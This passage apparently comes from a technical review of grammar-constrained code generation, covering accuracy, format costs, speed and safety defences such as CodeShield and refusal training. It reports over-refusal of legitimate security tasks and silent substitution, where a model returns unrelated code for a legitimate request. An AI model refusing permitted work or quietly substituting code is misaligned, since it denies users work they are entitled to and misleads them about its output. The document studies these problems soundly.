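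*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) added type rules to the mask. The method more than halved compilation errors in TypeScript when models wrote, translated or repaired code, and the paper reports that more programs also passed their tests. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) aims for a stronger guarantee, that scripts will finish and run without errors, though they can still give the wrong answer.

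The gain in passing tests is now disputed. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* repeated the TypeScript comparison with the same six models, three temperature settings and ten runs per setting. Free decoding passed more tests in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22 of them. The table shows the results for HumanEval at the lowest temperature.

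| Model | Passed tests, free | Passed tests, constrained | Compiled, free | Compiled, constrained | Ran out of time or tokens, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 6.0% |
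| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 4.4% |

The constraint helped some models write code that compiled, mainly weaker models at high temperature. At the highest temperature, for example, CodeLlama-34B's programs compiled 92.0% of the time with the constraint and 85.5% without it. But the programs still did not pass more tests.

The paper attributes much of the loss to programs left unfinished. Each attempt was limited to 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens, and free decoding almost never reached either limit. Unfinished programs could account for most or all of the gap in five of the six models. They can't account for all of the 10 points that Qwen-2.5-32B lost, because only 3.5% of its attempts ran out of time or tokens. Its finished programs must also have been wrong more often.

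The type checker behind this test was incomplete. It did not support imports, user-defined types or several other common TypeScript features, so it rejected many programs that the real compiler would accept. When the same researchers used a complete syntax constraint instead, code from constrained decoding passed more tests than code from free decoding, by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they made the syntax constraint incomplete, performance fell by up to 97% compared with the complete version.

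Further training partly fixes the problem. After the researchers fine-tuned models to follow the incomplete type constraint, attempts ran out of time 53% to 73% less often and out of tokens 74% to 94% less often. The gap with unconstrained decoding narrowed and in some cases disappeared.

A complete Python grammar should therefore do little harm to correctness, and may improve it quite a lot for a small model. The benefit is much smaller for larger models, probably because they already make few syntax errors. For a strong model, the main reason to use a code grammar is to guarantee that the output parses.

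### The dispute about format and accuracy

A larger body of research asks whether structured output makes models worse at reasoning. Most of it concerns JSON and mathematics, not code. To see where the researchers disagree, let $F$ be a model's accuracy when it answers freely, $A$ its accuracy when the prompt asks for a format, and $M$ its accuracy when a mask also enforces that format. The total loss then splits into two parts:

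$$F - M = (F - A) + (A - M)$$

The first part is the cost of the request and the second is the cost of enforcement.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that most of the loss comes from requesting a format rather than from the mask that enforces it. They tested six open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, with output in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Requesting a format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without the mask.

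Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, on 200 grade-school word problems from a benchmark called GSM8K:

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 90.9% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy, JSON requested | 95.1% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy, JSON enforced | 93.9% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Cost of request (points) | −4.2 | −5.7 | 3.4 |
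| Cost of enforcement (points) | 1.2 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

Two of the three models did better when the prompt asked for JSON, which is why their figures are negative. Verma describes the enforced result for gpt-oss-20b as noisy, so most of the evidence for a large loss from enforcement comes from Llama-3.1-8B.

Qwen3-8B is the only model in both studies. On Verma's easy problems, the request helped it and the mask lowered its score by 1.2 points. On the harder mathematics in *The Format Tax*, asking for JSON lowered its score by 9.1 points, and enforcing JSON brought the total loss to 15.6 points. The effects of the request and the mask therefore don't depend on the model alone.

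To explain this, Fan (2026) proposes in *Capacity, Not Format* that a model loses accuracy when a task already takes most of its ability and the format competes for what remains. On GSM8K, JSON changed the accuracy of four commercial models by at most 4 points. On the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%.

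Longer instructions alone do not explain these losses, because Haiku's accuracy stayed at 80.7% when a prompt asked for the same information in ordinary prose. However, much of Haiku's loss under JSON came from the length limit, which about half of its answers hit. With four times the limit, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and barely improved when Fan raised it.

"Capacity" is somewhat loose here. Sonnet and Haiku were about equally accurate in prose, so accuracy alone would not have predicted which model JSON would hurt. Fan points instead to the length of their solutions. On problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Fan's study covers only prompts, the provider's JSON mode and tool calls, not grammar-constrained decoding, so it helps explain the harm from requesting JSON more than the harm from masking tokens.

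The averages in *The Format Tax* also don't show some failures much like that of Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano did well with a JSON mask but lost 59 points on mathematics with an XML grammar, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. An older model, gpt-5-nano, scored 86.7% on the same XML prompt. Lee and colleagues suggest that the newer model's training concentrated on JSON. A mask therefore seems to lower scores slightly for most models and severely for a few, and a developer can find out its effect only by testing the chosen model with the chosen grammar.

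Letting models reason freely before they give a formatted answer recovers most of the loss. Lee and colleagues had models answer in prose, then convert the answer in a second call. Accuracy improved significantly over the single call in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. Letting models think before they answered improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but worsened it in 11. In Fan's tests, reasoning first recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

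### How much carries over to code

Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to code synthesis, where a constraint expresses what makes the output correct as well as how to present it. JSON in a mathematics test is only a format for the answer, whereas the program in a coding task is the answer itself. The model has also been trained on a great deal of code in that form. Asking for Python is therefore unlikely to reduce the quality of the answer as much as asking for a mathematical solution inside a complicated JSON record.

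Having less room to reason probably hurts code too. A model that would normally plan a difficult function in prose can plan only in comments if a Python grammar applies from the first token. In Fan's harshest condition, the interface forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer as a tool call. The model usually wrote the call without any reasoning, and its accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 60% to 10%. No one seems to have run the equivalent test on programming tasks with a code grammar.

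An unconstrained stage before the constrained one would let a model refuse in prose and could also protect the quality of legitimate code, but the two-call method in *The Format Tax* roughly doubles the number of tokens. Models that already reason outside the grammar would presumably gain less from the extra stage.

### Speed

Verma found that a JSON mask increased the time per token by 5% to 27% on a recent version of vLLM, for two 8-billion-parameter models at two batch sizes. That slowdown is small enough for most services. But in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) reported that constrained responses took between 3.6 and 8.2 times as long as unconstrained ones, also on vLLM.

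Verma compared tokens per second, while Galeone and colleagues compared the time for a whole response, which also depends on how much the model writes. In their constrained conditions, Galeone and colleagues also left the format instructions out of the prompt and relied on the mask alone. Lee and colleagues excluded that combination because it produces incoherent output. In the Galeone study, more than half of Gemma 2-9B's constrained outputs were exact duplicates. Galeone and colleagues also work for the company whose prompt optimiser they compared with constrained decoding. Verma's figure is probably the better guide for a properly prompted model, although a large code grammar could be slower than a JSON schema.

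### What CodeShield costs

Zhang, Lu and Li used HumanEval and MBPP to measure coding ability before and after safety training. The table gives the average over the two benchmarks.

| Model | Score | Untreated | Refusal-only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | pass@1 | 68.60% | 65.43% | 66.94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | pass@3 | 83.51% | 82.10% | 80.88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | 49.29% | 44.93% | 51.53% |
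| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@3 | 68.46% | 69.23% | 71.74% |
| LLaMA3-8B | pass@1 | 53.70% | 45.15% | 46.92% |
| LLaMA3-8B | pass@3 | 67.25% | 59.68% | 62.91% |

With CodeShield, pass@1 fell by 1.7 points for the Coder model and 6.8 for LLaMA3-8B, but rose by 2.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. All three models did better with CodeShield than with refusal-only training, so teaching a model to write harmless substitute code doesn't seem to damage its coding any more than teaching it to refuse does.

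The paper calls the loss acceptable, which is fair for the two Qwen models but generous for LLaMA3-8B. LLaMA3-8B's pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 53.66% to 47.36%, or from about 88 of the 164 tasks solved on an average run to about 78. With three attempts at each task, it solved 104 instead of 113. Its score on MBPP fell by a similar amount, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

These changes are hard to interpret because CodeShield's training includes 40,000 ordinary coding tasks, which may improve a model's coding while the safety pairs damage it. The scores show only the net effect, so if the safety pairs lowered a model's score by 5 points and the coding tasks raised it by 3, the table would show a loss of 2. A provider that had already trained its model on plenty of code might gain nothing from the extra tasks and see the full loss of 5.

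Refusal-only training included the same coding tasks, so the extra data can't be the reason CodeShield does better. But the comparison didn't include a model trained on those tasks without any safety training, which is needed to calculate how much the safety training reduces code quality.

Qwen2.5-7B's gain deserves particular caution. It came entirely from MBPP, where pass@1 rose from 37.40% to 44.93%, while its HumanEval score fell by 3 points. The untreated model beat LLaMA3-8B on HumanEval but trailed it by 16 points on MBPP, which suggests that something specific to MBPP lowered its score, perhaps the way it presented its answers. The added coding examples might have fixed such a problem without improving the model's coding ability.

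Using more harmless snippets did not seem to increase the loss. When Zhang, Lu and Li raised the number of snippets per request from one to ten, pass@1 stayed nearly the same in the two Qwen models. They did not run this test on LLaMA3-8B, the model that lost the most.

### What the coding benchmarks leave out

A loss on the short exercises in HumanEval and MBPP might be larger in a long program, where one mistake can break the whole program. It might also be smaller if the model can run the code and repair it. Zhang, Lu and Li did not test either case. The TypeScript study could not use repository-level benchmarks because existing constraints cover only part of the language.

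HumanEval's exercises include no security work, so a model could keep the same score after a defence is added and still fail whenever a user asked it to parse a malware sample or test a login page.

Silent substitution, in which the model returns unrelated code for a legitimate request, would be hard to detect in these scores because pass@k counts both an unrelated program and a faulty attempt at the task as failures. Some of the ten HumanEval tasks that LLaMA3-8B lost could in principle be substitutions, but someone would have to read the failed programs to find out. The paper also does not report pass@k with a grammar applied, which is when substitution is most likely.

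A better test would use legitimate security tasks with unit tests and run each task with and without a grammar, both before and after the safety training. It would sort the results into working code, faulty attempts, visible refusals and unrelated programs.

### Legitimate security work that models decline

Campbell and colleagues' study of a student defence competition remains the closest measurement of over-refusal in this kind of work. The overall rate was 12.2%, but it varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined or deflected 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The rate varied at least as much by type of task, from 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% for responding to incidents to zero for analysing logs.

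Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. The rate rose to 50.0% when the prompt also stated that the user had permission. These comparisons don't prove that the words caused the refusals, because prompts that contain them may also ask for riskier things. Campbell and colleagues found that a prompt's general meaning predicted refusals much better than its keywords did. Given a random refused prompt and a random answered one, a predictor based on meaning would rate the refused prompt as more likely to be refused 83% of the time, compared with 57% for a predictor based on risky words and claims of authorisation.

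The prompts covered security work in general, not only coding. The filters tested in *SpecCloak* wrongly flagged between 9% and 21% of legitimate coding requests. No comparable measurement appears to exist for the newest models, or for any model constrained by a code grammar.

Refusals of this kind could easily cost security users more than the training does. If a model declines or replaces a share $f$ of legitimate requests, and a share $q$ of its other programs work, the share of requests that end in working code is

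$$q\,(1-f)$$

Suppose Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with CodeShield declined or replaced 12.2% of a security team's tasks, the average rate in the competition, and solved 66.94% of the rest. The team would get working code for only 58.8% of its tasks, a further loss of about 8 points, which is nearly five times the drop that safety training caused for this model on the benchmarks. But if security made up 5% of the service's traffic, the overall pass rate would fall by only 0.4 points, and a provider that watched only that rate would probably miss the problem. The calculation assumes that the model's benchmark score and the competition's refusal rate would both apply to this team, which no one has tested.

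Better refusal rules might reduce the defences' drawbacks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of scanning a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be routine testing or the first step of a break-in. The framework scores a request on how directly it contributes to an attack, how much damage could follow, how much it helps defenders, how often legitimate users make such requests, and how technically complex it is. Rules like these leave a user's intent uncertain, but they make a provider weigh the damage from a mistaken refusal as well as from a harmful answer.

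### The defences compared

The table shows how each defence would affect honest users. "By design" marks an effect that follows from how the defence works, and "not measured" means there appears to be no published figure for code generation. Only three of these defences have published tests under constrained decoding. Refusal-only training and CodeShield were tested with code grammars, and circuit breakers with JSON schemas.

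| Defence | Valid output | Visible refusal | Code quality | Added delay | Who can deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled refusal outside the grammar | For answers, not refusals | Yes, if the caller checks the label | Not measured | None from the label, by design | Hosted service |
| Refusal branch in every grammar | Yes, under the extended grammar | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | Whoever runs the decoder, with a trained model |
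| Free stage before the grammar | Yes, once the service removes the free text | Yes, with a label | Not measured; reasoning first helped in mathematics | Longer wait for the first line of code | Whoever runs the decoder |
| Unmaskable refusal token | For answers, not refusals | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | Whoever runs the decoder, with a trained model |
| Refusal-only training | Yes | Mostly in free decoding | pass@1 down 3.2 to 8.6 points | None, by design | Model developer |
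| CodeShield | Yes | Only in free decoding | pass@1 between 6.8 points down and 2.2 up | None, by design | Model developer |
| Deeper refusal training | Yes | Mostly in free decoding | Not measured | None, by design | Model developer |
| Circuit breakers | 148 of 200 JSON schemas, compared with 146 without them | No | Not measured | None, by design | Model developer |
| Request filter | For answers, not refusals | Yes, with a label | Wrongly flagged 9% to 21% of legitimate coding requests | 1.1% to 18.7% of median response time, for short replies | Any host |
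| Refusal check before masking | For answers, not refusals | Yes, with a label | Not measured | 2.2% to 4.3% in a similar test without a grammar | Host that controls the decoder |
| Output classifier | For answers; an early stop can leave partial code | Yes, with a label | Not measured | Wait for the whole program, or a running check | Any host |
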